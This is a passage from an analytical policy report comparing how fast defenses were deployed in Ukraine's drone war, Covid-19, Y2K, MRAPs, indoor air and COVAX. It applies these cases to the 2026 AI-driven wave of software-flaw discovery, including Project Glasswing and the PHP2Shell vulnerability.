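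The government also made buying easier. Combat units choose some of their own drones on a state marketplace, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026), while an agency handles contracts and payment. Items in stock reach units in nine days on average, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026), but that average doesn't include production time. Officials also approve new designs quickly, clearing 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

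This speed causes problems. Volunteers, companies and soldiers may all alter a weapon, sometimes just before it is used, so the version used may differ from the one tested. When it kills the wrong people, Schwennesen and colleagues warn, it may be unclear who is responsible. Units also ended up with so many kinds of drone that the industry has begun to standardize them.

### What stayed slow

Cheap drones cannot stop ballistic missiles. Stopping them takes expensive interceptors such as the American Patriot. Russia fired at least 126 ballistic missiles in July 2026, the most in any month of the war, while Ukraine's stock of Patriots was shrinking. The planned increase in American production will take until 2030.

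Ukraine also used Western fighter jets, including F-16s, to shoot down well over 2,500 attack and decoy drones. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a London defense institute, found that this uses up the aircraft's limited flying hours too quickly. He would save the jets for cruise missiles and other targets that cheaper weapons struggle to hit.

Western companies were slower than Ukrainian ones to fix weapons that Russia had learned to jam. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that they sent Washington their data on Excalibur and got no answer. An American defense official denied that bureaucracy was to blame, and said some fixes had arrived within hours or days. But Rob Lee, an analyst of the war, thinks many Western defense companies lack the urgency of Russian ones.

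Drone production could grow faster with more money. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that $25 billion to $40 billion of Ukraine's defense production capacity is underused because nobody has paid for its output. By contrast, factory capacity limited Patriot production.

### When the opponent speeds up too

In Ukraine, the same emergency sped up both sides. Suppose a new radio reaches most Ukrainian units two months after its first use, and Russian jammers defeat it after three. Ukraine gets the full benefit for one month in every three, provided it has another new radio ready each time. The share of time with full protection is

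1 − D/C

where D is the deployment time and C is the countermeasure cycle. If Ukraine cuts its deployment time to one month, it is fully protected for two months in every three. But if Russia also halves its countermeasure cycle, to a month and a half, the share falls back to a third. Deploying twice as fast gains nothing in the long run against an opponent who also adapts twice as fast.

The formula makes countermeasures look more decisive than they usually are. JDAMs stayed useful after Russian jammers caught up, and an army that can switch among many frequencies forces the enemy to buy jammers for all of them. An army that stopped adapting would soon be much worse off. A small lead in speed can also matter on the ground. Horowitz and colleagues credit Ukraine's faster deployment of drones with helping it retake 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, the same month that Russian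 units lost access to Starlink.

### How far this applies to AI-enabled attackers

Cyber defense is the closest match to the drone war in Ukraine. An attacker can rewrite malicious code about as easily as a Ukrainian programmer can update a drone's radio, and AI tools are helping attackers do it faster. If hospitals take six months to install a new intrusion detection tool and attackers learn to evade it in three, it will be out of date before most hospitals have it. AI may help the tool's developers respond just as quickly, but the hospitals would still have to install each update.

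Software patches stay effective longer than jammers. A drone pilot can defeat a jammer by changing frequency, but once engineers have properly fixed a software flaw and users have installed the fix, attackers have to find another flaw. Software therefore becomes more secure over time, as long as defenders remove flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

Some defenses against biological attack are even harder to get around. A good respirator filters out airborne particles whatever genes they carry, so redesigning a virus would not help it get through. A vaccine aimed at one protein is easier to evade because an attacker could alter that protein, but doing so takes laboratory work that may fail. The countermeasure cycle for biological defenses is probably much longer than the two weeks to three months that Bendett found in Ukraine. But Ukrainian engineers learned by losing thousands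 of cheap drones and studying the losses. Repeated failures on that scale would be unacceptable in a pandemic, so the defenses have to work well the first time.

The conditions that let Ukraine move quickly are also rare among the organizations that AI-enabled attackers might target. Most water utilities have no programmers, and a hospital cannot find a working security tool by trial and error if each failure shuts down its wards. Large technology companies are better placed because they employ many engineers and can test a change on a few machines before deploying it everywhere.

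The Starlink case is closer to what AI companies can do with the models they host. A company can cut off an attacker who depends on its service, forcing the attacker to find a substitute. That was estimated to take Russian drone units about six months. It might take an attacker using a leading AI model about eight, because models that anyone can download typically lag the leading ones by that long. Cutting off access does not stop an attacker who has already downloaded a model, since nobody can switch off that copy.

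Shutting out the Russian terminals also required a list of Ukraine's own. An AI company that copied this method would offer its strongest hacking tools only to defenders it had verified, so a small water utility that never applied would be locked out along with the attackers.

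## When a threat counts as visible, and to whom

A threat can be obvious to one group and invisible to another, and a response usually needs several groups to act. The Russian developer who built an encrypted drone radio in 2023 was right about jamming, but the procurement officials who decided what the army flew mocked the radio.

Specialists can raise the alarm and begin designing a defense, usually on a small budget. Officials can issue orders and suspend normal procedures. Legislatures, finance ministries and company boards decide whether to fund the work. The public puts pressure on all of them, and some defenses, such as vaccination, fail if people refuse to take part. The mobilization argument depends mainly on officials and funders. When only specialists have noticed a threat, the recognition lag has begun but not ended.

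### What convinces people

Harm that has already happened is the most persuasive evidence of a threat, but waiting for it means that people are hurt first. The American government stopped civilian car production two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when Europe had already been at war for more than two years.

Harm in another country can also make a threat visible. Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes while German armies were breaking through in France. But people can always tell themselves that their own country is different or better prepared.

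A demonstration shows that an attack is possible before anyone suffers one. In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles three days after the story appeared. Its engineers already knew about the flaw, because the researchers had been sharing their findings with the company for months. Trials that measure how much an AI model helps novices are also demonstrations, though less vivid.

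The last possibility is a forecast with a specific date, which can mobilize people before anything has happened, as the year-2000 computer problem did. Forecasts of AI-enabled attacks lack that advantage because nobody can name the day on which a freely downloadable AI model will gain a particular skill.

### January to March 2020

Specialists saw the first signs of Covid-19 two weeks before Chinese scientists published the genome. The Chinese dates below come from *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* and *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*, and most of the American dates come from *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021).

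| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A hospital in Hubei province reports several cases of unexplained pneumonia |
| 31 December | China informs the World Health Organization (WHO) |
| 7 January 2020 | Chinese virologists isolate the virus; the US disease control agency sets up an emergency response team |
| 10 January | Scientists publish the genome |
| 20 January | The United States reports its first case |
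| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency |
| Late February | Doctors find the first known community spread in the United States |
| 2 March | The British prime minister chairs his first crisis meeting on the virus |
| 6 March | An $8.3 billion emergency package becomes American law |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| 16 March | The British government advises people to avoid contact with others |
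| 23 March | The United Kingdom begins its first lockdown |

Some experts outside China reacted within days. Jeremy Farrar, who ran the British medical charity Wellcome Trust, raised the alarm with two senior colleagues on 3 January, according to an account the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released.

Early statements from China were also misleading. On 11 January, an expert whom Beijing had sent to Wuhan said the spread was under control and an epidemic could be avoided. City health officials said they had no evidence that the virus passed between people. It would be harsh to blame a foreign government for not mobilizing on that information.

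By the end of January there was much less excuse for inaction. The journalist Aditi Tandon reported that an independent panel that reviewed the global response thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January, eight days before the WHO declared one. After the declaration, the British government took another 46 days to ask people to avoid contact. According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, the panel asked why the declaration had not prompted more action and called February 2020 a lost month.

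Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry, found in *Module 2 Report* (2025) that all four governments in the United Kingdom knew the worst-case scenario, in which up to 80% of the population would be infected. They still failed to grasp how serious or urgent the danger was. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* partly blames misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. Britain also did too little testing to see how far the virus had spread. By 13 March 2020, officials could tell that the true number of cases was several times higher than they had thought.

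Detecting a threat can require equipment and staff that somebody has to pay for beforehand. A country with more tests would have recognized COVID-19 sooner, and so might a country with more recent experience of a similar outbreak. SARS had hit Taiwan badly in 2003, and Taiwanese officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019.

In Britain, infections in mid-March were doubling every three or four days, so a week's delay meant about four times as many. The inquiry cites modeling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The exact figure depends on how much people had already reduced their contacts on their own, which is hard to measure. A week's delay matters far less for a vaccine program, which takes many months anyway.

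Legislators approved money quickly once they were convinced. The $8.3 billion package became law two days after its introduction, and a $2 trillion relief law followed on 27 March. But the first law came 36 days after the WHO's declaration and 66 days after China's report.

### The year-2000 problem

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits, and many of their programs would read "00" as 1900. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) reports that programmers expected the problem to disappear as owners replaced their machines. The computer scientist Bob Bemer published warnings in the 1970s, but most organizations didn't start serious repairs until around 1995.

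Even then, the people who paid were slow to take it seriously. In February 1999, ten months before the deadline, the Senate committee complained that corporate boards still saw Y2K as a technical matter that did not deserve executives' attention. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on the problem in December 1998, and John Koskinen, who led the White House effort, said that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries attended the second meeting six months later, and nearly all had a serious national program.

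The fixed date explains much of that change. A manager could work backward from 1 January 2000, and nobody could postpone the date or argue that the threat might come later. Companies also began to ask whether their suppliers would be ready; banks checked the telephone companies, which were checking the power companies. Congress helped in 1998 by limiting the liability of firms that shared information in good faith.

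The Senate committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) puts American spending at about $100 billion, including roughly $8.5 billion by the federal government. Consultants' estimates ran from $134 billion to $225 billion. The date change caused only small failures, including late Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange.

Skeptics of Y2K spending can point to Italy, Spain and Russia, which most analysts think spent less per person and which also had little disruption. The Senate's Y2K committee was surprised by how well other countries did and offered several explanations. Late starters could use American tools and experience, and many did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realized. Some switched to manual operation or turned their computers' clocks back. Countries with fewer computers also had less to lose.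 Some failures also went unreported. Official government reports from 32 countries listed no incidents, although reliable news services had found many in those countries. Senator Bob Bennett, the committee's chairman, told the Senate that people abroad had been too embarrassed to discuss their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

The committee concluded that the spending was necessary, but for nearly two years it had urged people to spend. Its report contains the best evidence that the threat was exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of *embedded chips*, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and elevators, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. By then organizations had spent most of the money.

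The spending was probably justified for old payment and record systems, where programmers found and corrected real date errors, but probably excessive for embedded chips. The net cost was also lower than the headline figure, because some organizations used the money to replace systems they would have had to replace within a few years.

Successful prevention creates this dispute because it removes the failures that would have proved the danger. Some evidence can survive, since repair teams can record the faults they find and researchers can compare organizations that prepared with similar ones that did not. Few people collected such records systematically before 2000. A developer who withholds a dangerous AI model will face the same difficulty if no attack follows, because critics can say that none was coming.

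### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have studied why some shocks change policy and others do not. In a 1984 book, John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes them as problem recognition, the development of workable proposals, and the political environment, which includes elections and changes in the public mood. When the three come together, a *policy window* opens, and people with a favored proposal have a chance to get it adopted. A disaster can push a problem to the top of the agenda, but people still have to develop a workable proposal.

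Thomas Birkland made the idea of a focusing event easier to test by defining a *potential focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes or reveals harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He used the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get. Birkland (1998), *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field. The effects depend on which groups are active in that field.

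The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year after a long deadlock. American school shootings also get intense attention, but they seldom lead to new laws. DeLeo and colleagues explain that when an issue is bitterly contested, each side rushes to promote its own account of the problem and its own solution. They also cite research finding that a single event rarely opens a window for policy change, and that repeated experience is more likely to. Interest tends to fade once people learn what the solutions cost, and some laws passed after a disaster only give more money to existing programs.

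Covid-19 fits Birkland's definition poorly. DeLeo and colleagues point out that it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and that American officials knew about it before the public did. It still took over the agenda. Congress had passed eleven laws on Covid-19 by mid-August 2020, but these dealt with the immediate damage and did little to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues were writing early, so their evidence is more useful for judging the speed of relief than the eventual reforms. The vaccine program was also a relief effort, and it did get vaccines to people.

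Public attention may last only months, which is a problem for defenses that take years to deploy. Willow Run took three years to reach full output. A government therefore has to commit most of the money while attention lasts, and it needs a plan that is ready to fund. Attacks on hospitals and water utilities may add up gradually, as disease cases do, without any single event that everyone notices.

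### How long each mobilization waited

The compression factor is measured from the decision to build a defense, so it excludes the recognition lag. In the cases so far, the lags were roughly as follows.

| Response | First clear sign | Decision to mobilize | Recognition lag | Time from decision to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Covid-19 vaccines | Report to the WHO, 31 December 2019 | Warp Speed, 15 May 2020 | 4.5 months | 12 months, until half of adults were vaccinated |
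| American military aircraft | War in Europe, September 1939 | Roosevelt's request, May 1940 | 8 months | 46 months, until peak output |
| Rheinmetall's shell plant | Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Start of construction, spring 2024 | about 27 months | 15 months, until opening |
| American TNT plant | Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Order, late 2024 | about 33 months | over 3 years, if it opens in 2028 as planned |
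| Blocking Starlink on Russian drones | First terminals on cheap drones, November 2025 | SpaceX's restrictions, 1 February 2026 | up to 3 months | 4 days |
| Year-2000 repairs | Published warnings, 1970s | Serious repairs, about 1995 | about 20 years | about 5 years |

The lag made little difference to the year-2000 repairs, because the warning time was even longer, but it mattered a great deal for the German shell plant. The plant was built in fifteen months, which is fast for a factory, but it opened 42 months after the invasion. A builder who started on the day of the invasion and took three times as long would have finished only three months after the plant actually opened.

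The seven months from Warp Speed's announcement to the first authorized vaccine leave out the four and a half months before the announcement. The better-known figure of 11 months, from the genome to the vaccine, includes nearly all of that earlier period.

These lags are uncertain because they depend on which event is chosen as the first clear sign, and that choice is easier in hindsight. Dating the aircraft case from the Munich crisis of September 1938 would give a lag of 20 months instead of 8. Not all of the delay came from failing to see the threat. Rheinmetall needed customers before it would build, and Ukraine needed SpaceX to cooperate.

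Many threats also fade after their early signs appear. SARS killed 774 people and then died out, and bird flu in Vietnam stopped at around 100 cases. Farrar counted both as warnings of what was coming, but a government that had mobilized fully against each would have spent heavily on diseases that disappeared by themselves. Small early steps cost much less if the threat fades. Moderna and the NIH had their vaccine in human trials two months before the government announced Warp Speed, without waiting for officials to agree that Covid-19 was an emergency on the scale of a war.

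## Recognized threats that still met a slow response

In the four cases below, officials accepted that a danger was real, and the defense still came late. These cases were chosen because they were slow, so their selection bias is the opposite of that in the Warp Speed and Liberty ship cases. They can show that recognizing a threat is not enough to ensure a fast deployment, but not how often recognized threats meet a slow response.

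### Mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq

Marine Corps leaders recognized the threat from roadside bombs by January 2004, when they decided to add armor to every vehicle the Corps had in Iraq. The best protection available was the mine-resistant ambush protected vehicle, or MRAP, a truck with a V-shaped armored hull that pushes a blast outward instead of up into the cabin. According to the Congressional Research Service (2009), defense officials put the casualty rate at 6% in MRAPs and 22% in armored Humvees, the light trucks most troops were using.

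| Date | Event | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Marine commanders in Iraq ask for 1,169 MRAPs | 0 |
| August 2005 | Marine Corps staff stop processing the request | 6 |
| November 2006 | First contract and orders, for 144 vehicles | 21 |
| February 2007 | First deliveries | 24 |
| May 2007 | The defense secretary makes MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchase | 27 |
| March 2008 | Companies have built 6,935 vehicles | 37 |
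| July 2009 | Companies have built 16,204 vehicles | 53 |

The Marine Corps waited 21 months for a contract to buy mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs), and only three more for the first vehicle. *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), a report by the Department of Defense Inspector General, explains the delay in the contract. In June 2005, the head of the Marine Corps ordered armored Humvees to replace all other Humvees in Iraq. The staff who handled equipment requests took this as the answer to roadside bombs and dropped the MRAP request without sending it to the council that could approve it. The head of the Marine Corps later told auditors that he had not meant to rule out MRAPs.

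The Marine Corps had reasons to prefer Humvees. A production line was already running, most bombs at the time struck vehicles from the side, and some of the MRAPs in Iraq were unreliable. The general who signed the request for MRAPs told auditors that armored Humvees met the threat in 2005 and that he had expected MRAPs within two to five years, although the request called the need urgent. In the summer of 2006, insurgents responded to the better Humvees by planting more bombs under the road to hit them from below, where they were weakest.

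But the Marine Corps could have bought both. In April 2005, a Pentagon task force released $92 million for 122 similar vehicles for bomb-disposal teams. The first reached the field that August, the same month staff stopped work on the larger request. The inspector general also found that the Pentagon had known about the threat and the V-shaped hull before the war began in 2003.

Production grew fast once the defense secretary stepped in. Sullivan (2009), in *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*, told Congress that the Pentagon did this by signing contracts with nine companies, choosing only proven designs, and ordering thousands of vehicles before testing was complete. It also paid to expand steel and tire production, and some companies bought steel at their own risk before they had orders.

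Sullivan, a GAO official, thought other programs could copy the competition and the proven designs, but not the top-priority rating or the emergency funding. Such ratings lose their value when many programs have them, as happened with steel in 1942. If several AI-enabled threats arrived together, only one defense could have first priority.

### Covid-19 tests in February 2020

The American health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had already designed a test, and the FDA authorized it on 4 February, one day after receiving the complete application. On 10 February, the CDC told the FDA that ten public health laboratories could not get one of the test's components to work, and two days later the number was 26.

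No other test had authorization until 29 February, and the government had no plan for a failure. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) describes how FDA officials assumed that dozens of laboratories were testing patients. On 21 February, the CDC told them that the number was seven. (HHS is the health department, to which both agencies belong.)

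The quickest fix was to leave out the faulty component, which was there in case the virus mutated. Laboratories could do this with the kits they already had and still get accurate results. The CDC began considering this on 15 February, and the FDA allowed it on 26 February after the CDC sent data. If American infections were doubling every three or four days, as British ones were in mid-March, they would have grown roughly 30-fold to 80-fold in the 19 days between the first report of faulty kits and the first authorization of another test.

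A second audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), looked at how the CDC made the kits. The agency gave the job to a research laboratory that had two or three scientists and no procedures for making test kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some part-time. Outside manufacturers needed at least two weeks to supply the viral material for checking the test, so the lead laboratory pressed another CDC laboratory to make it alongside the kit's own ingredients. The other laboratory normally avoided making the two together because one could contaminate the other. The CDC shipped kits before finishing quality control.

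An FDA official who visited the laboratories blamed contamination. The CDC did its own analysis but could not determine whether contamination or another error was the cause. Either way, time pressure made people skip the steps that would have caught the fault, so urgency probably caused part of the delay.

Private companies could not fill the gap because most had trouble getting virus samples to test their products on. In one survey, 77% of the 226 developers who tried to get samples found it at least somewhat difficult. Many laboratories also didn't know that they could apply for authorization themselves.

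Testing then expanded quickly. From 29 February, the FDA let qualified laboratories start using their own tests before it had reviewed them, and 245 had told the agency they were doing so by 11 May. Manufacturers released over a million tests in the first week of March and over 10 million in the third. But test quality suffered. By the end of April, companies were selling 164 antibody tests that the FDA had not reviewed, and the agency tightened the rules in May.

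This case is a weaker test of premise 2 than the MRAP case, because many senior officials in February did not yet grasp how bad the epidemic would be. But the people making and authorizing the diagnostic test treated it as urgent and still lost most of a month.

### Cleaner indoor air

By the spring of 2021, the WHO and the CDC both accepted that people could catch Covid-19 from virus particles lingering in indoor air. Ventilation, filters and respirators would also work against an engineered virus. The equipment was already on the market.

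In June 2023, ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published Standard 241, a voluntary standard for how much clean air a room needs during an outbreak. It counts filtered air as well as air from outside. In *Are We There Yet* (2026), William Bahnfleth, who led the committee that wrote Standard 241, reports that it is still going through public review and that the minimum design standard for non-residential buildings still has its pre-Covid filtration requirements. However, a standard for homes has an appendix that includes the main requirements of 241.

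In a late-2021 survey of American school districts, just over half felt they had access to money for further air improvements, and more than a quarter planned no new changes, according to CleanLink's *ASHRAE Provides Additional Findings To IAQ In Schools Report*. Boston University's *Toward healthier air in schools* (2025) found that there were still very few rules on the air inside schools, most investment was voluntary, and progress was slow.

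*Boston's Otis Elementary Now Meets ASHRAE 241 Benchmark* (ACHR News, 2026) reports that one Boston elementary school now meets Standard 241 and raises the question of who will pay to upgrade the next thousand schools. Peter Cantone of Smart Air Defense, which has a financial interest in the question, told the trade publication that school leaders are often afraid to measure their air because they will be blamed if they find a problem they can't afford to fix.

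A member of the Standard 241 committee has cited an estimate that better indoor air brings benefits worth 18 to 47 times its cost, according to ACHR News' *How ASHRAE Standard 241 Controls Infectious Aerosols*. Even if that is ten times too high, the benefits would be about two to five times the cost. But when a school district pays for better air, much of the benefit goes to pupils' families, their employers and local hospitals.

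Vaccines and past infections had made Covid-19 much less deadly by 2023. That would justify doing the work at an ordinary pace, but it is a poor reason to leave the minimum requirements for offices and schools as they were before the pandemic.

### Vaccines for low-income countries

Half of American adults were fully vaccinated 501 days after scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus. By 20 December 2021, 710 days after the genome's publication, only 7% of people in low-income countries had received even one dose, according to KFF's *A Year of Vaccine Inequity* (2021).

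Governments had anticipated this, and in 2020 they set up COVAX, a program to buy vaccines for the whole world, with 193 participating countries and territories. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, ran its purchasing. COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021, but its forecast fell from about 1.9 billion in June to 1.4 billion in September (Paton 2021, *Global COVID vaccine program Covax falls short of its distribution target*). It delivered just under 1 billion, most of them late in the year.

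COVAX ordered vaccines later than the United States, Britain and the European Union, which had already invested in manufacturers and ordered doses for their own populations. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation, found that COVAX had signed only two binding contracts by the end of 2020, for 370 million doses in total. COVAX had also bargained for low prices, which may have led manufacturers to give its orders lower priority.

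It then depended heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. Gavi had paid $300 million in advance for 200 million doses, partly to help the company expand its factories, and planned to buy over a billion. In April 2021, a deadly wave of infections hit India and its government stopped vaccine exports. Most of the institute's 2021 output went to Indians.

The head of the WHO said in December 2021 that the world had made enough vaccine that year for every country to vaccinate 40% of its people by September, if governments had shared the doses equitably (UN Geneva, *WHO warns against blanket boosters*, 2021). At the end of the year, 92 of the WHO's 194 member states had still not reached 40% (UN News, 2021).

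By October, vaccine supply was holding back only about half of the countries still at risk of missing the target. Some doses arrived close to their expiry dates. Gavi approved $775 million in June to help countries give the vaccines, but little of it had reached them by December.

Poorer countries began receiving COVAX doses in February 2021, about two months after rich countries started vaccinating. They had waited years for earlier vaccines, so the emergency did shorten deployment for the poorest countries, though by much less than for the richest.

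Brazil did better by making its own supply. In June 2020, it arranged for two public institutes to produce vaccines developed by AstraZeneca and the Chinese company Sinovac. The government spent around $350 million on the AstraZeneca deal. The two deals provided 55% of Brazil's doses by the end of 2021, and COVAX provided 3%. Few low-income countries could have done the same, because the approach depended on institutes that already knew how to make vaccines.

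### Why accepting the threat was not enough

Four obstacles recur in these cases, although no case has all of them in full.

| Case | Who could decide | Who paid and who benefited | Separate adopters | Scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-resistant vehicles | Several offices, until the defense secretary stepped in | The Pentagon paid to protect its own troops | One main buyer | Armor steel and tires |
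| Covid-19 tests | The CDC made the test and the FDA authorized it, but neither had a fallback | Not a major obstacle | More than 100 laboratories | Virus samples and trained staff |
| Indoor air | Nobody | Building owners pay, and everyone inside benefits | Every school district and building owner | Money more than equipment |
| Vaccines for poor countries | Governments and manufacturers, more than COVAX | Rich countries would have had to wait longer for their own doses | About 190 countries | Doses |

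In all four cases, no one was effectively in charge of the whole response. Many offices handled the MRAP request and each could stop it, but none was responsible for getting vehicles to Iraq. The FDA dealt with the Covid-19 test's developer and not with the laboratories using it, so it learned from the press that few of them were testing. On paper, someone was in charge of COVAX, but they could not overrule India's export ban.

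The split between who pays and who benefits best explains the slow response on indoor air. A school district that buys filters protects people who will never contribute to its budget, just as a company that patches its web servers protects customers who are not billed for the work. Fear does little to change this, because even when parents are terrified of a virus, the district still has to choose between filters and teachers.

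Having many separate adopters makes every other problem worse, because each one has to find its own money and staff. One order from the defense secretary was enough to get MRAPs built, but no such order exists for ventilation in the roughly 13,000 school districts in the United States.

Scarce inputs were the easiest obstacle to remove when the buyer was rich and started early. The Pentagon paid for more steel and tire capacity. COVAX also paid for more vaccine capacity, but in a country it did not control.

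### Bad management or a real limit

Supporters of the mobilization argument can reply that bad management caused these delays and that people can fix bad management. They have good evidence in the cases of the MRAPs and the tests, neither of which involved a stage of fixed length. The vehicles already existed, and a single decision released them. The CDC's test design was sound, and contractors made millions of the tests within weeks of getting the work.

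But the mistakes were not isolated events. *Government Audit*, published by the watchdog group POGO, reports that auditors who examined 29 urgent Marine Corps requests found that it took about six months on average just to identify and approve a solution. The same offices will have the same habits in a new crisis, and it takes time to discover which habit is causing the delay. The FDA needed eleven days to learn that only seven laboratories were using the test. Agencies can correct such faults much more easily before an emergency, by naming a person in charge and rehearsing a fallback, so this reply supports preparing early more than it supports waiting.

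Management explains much less of the other two cases. India's government deliberately kept vaccines for its own people during a deadly wave, and rich countries knowingly bought ahead of COVAX. Both choices served the governments' own voters. A better manager at Gavi might have signed contracts some months sooner, but could not have made those governments wait their turn. Money and urgency can in principle overcome this kind of limit if somebody with enough of both decides to pay for other people's safety. In 2021 this happened only slowly and in part.

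### What this means for premise 2

Premise 2, that the visible threat caused the faster deployment, is partly true. Because they accepted a threat, regulators relaxed their rules, legislators released money and companies bought materials before they had contracts, all faster than they would have in calm times. But in each of the fast cases, someone also had the authority to place large orders, a buyer would pay for the whole quantity, and a usable design or platform already existed. Where one of these was missing, urgency did little or made people rush and make mistakes. Even all three may not be enough, as the 155 mm shell program shows.

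A government could buy and distribute some defenses against AI-enabled attacks itself, while others would depend on thousands of separate organizations. If respirators are the defense against an engineered virus, a government can order them from a few manufacturers and hand them out, much as the Pentagon bought MRAPs. Securing thousands of hospitals and water utilities is more like improving indoor air, because each one has its own budget and much of the harm from a successful attack falls on patients or on the town. A widely frightening attack would probably bring emergency money within weeks, but unless someone had already decided who would install the fixes and who would pay for the smallest utilities, much of the money would sit unspent, as Gavi's $775 million did.

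## How defenders responded to AI-enabled cyber threats in 2026

Installing a software patch requires no factory or clinical trial, so if a visible threat is enough to speed up defenses against AI-enabled harm, as assumed in premise 3, patching should be one of the first defenses to speed up. In 2026, AI systems found software flaws faster than companies and governments could repair them, and officials said publicly that the danger was real.

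### April to December

In April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but let selected organizations use it through a program called Project Glasswing to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Glasswing was an attempt to use an adaptation buffer, an idea Toner had described a year earlier.

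| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic introduces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| May | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells organizations to prepare for a wave of patches |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on AI and security |
| 22 June | The Five Eyes cyber agencies call for swift action |
| July | Microsoft fixes a record 622 flaws in one monthly release |
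| 21 October | PHP's developers release fixes for PHP2Shell |
| 13 November | The year's count of disclosed flaws passes 100,000 |
| Mid-November | Outages hit Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and Apple |
| 2 December | US agencies urge a faster move to post-quantum encryption |

Several of these dates come from *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). The 100,000 flaws were more than double the total for 2025. People close to the work disagreed about what would come next. On 9 November, The Register reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Five days later, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, expected a "vulnerability tsunami" within months.

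Officials recognized the threat quickly by the standards of earlier crises. The June order came about two months after Mythos appeared, while Operation Warp Speed began four and a half months after China first reported Covid-19. A House Republican Policy Committee summary (2026) describes models that can find unknown flaws and write working attacks with little human help. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) wrote that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk." CyberScoop reported that they expected advanced hacking abilities to reach the public within the year, even though AI companies were restricting access.

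The recognition lag looks longer if it is measured from an earlier date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues that the latest models continued a long-running trend rather than making a sudden jump. It cites researchers who predicted in early 2025, roughly correctly, that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. But a coding test score is an indirect warning, and a government seems unlikely to mobilize because of one.

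Funding and staffing lagged behind the statements. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the June order repeatedly mentions small infrastructure operators with few resources. Yet that spring the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the programs of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises such operators. CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of Trump's term, according to Mother Jones. Bank of America brought in about 1,000 contractors just to patch the flaws Mythos had found in the bank's systems. *After Mythos*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, had predicted that defenders would probably adapt more slowly than attackers unless governments gave them sustained support.

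### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Two members of a cyber-defense consortium led by OpenAI independently found a pair of severe flaws in it, which became known as PHP2Shell, according to the Hindustan Times. An attacker could use them to take control of a web server without logging in.

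On 20 October, PHP's developers gave advance notice to the organizations that package and distribute the language. The announcement came about 18 hours before the fix, so that staff everywhere could prepare to install it. But somebody accidentally released a video demonstrating the flaw more than 12 hours before the fix was due, and other people used AI to work out the attack from the video. Then a security company published its own version of the fix six hours early, which let anyone find the flaw by comparing it with the old code.

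Governments told affected organizations to take their systems offline until the fix arrived. Several European government sites went offline, and Wikipedia and the Internet Archive temporarily shut down some services. Disconnecting a server was the fastest defense available that day because it takes one decision and no testing. A government can tolerate closing a website for a day, but a hospital would find it much harder to work without its patient records.

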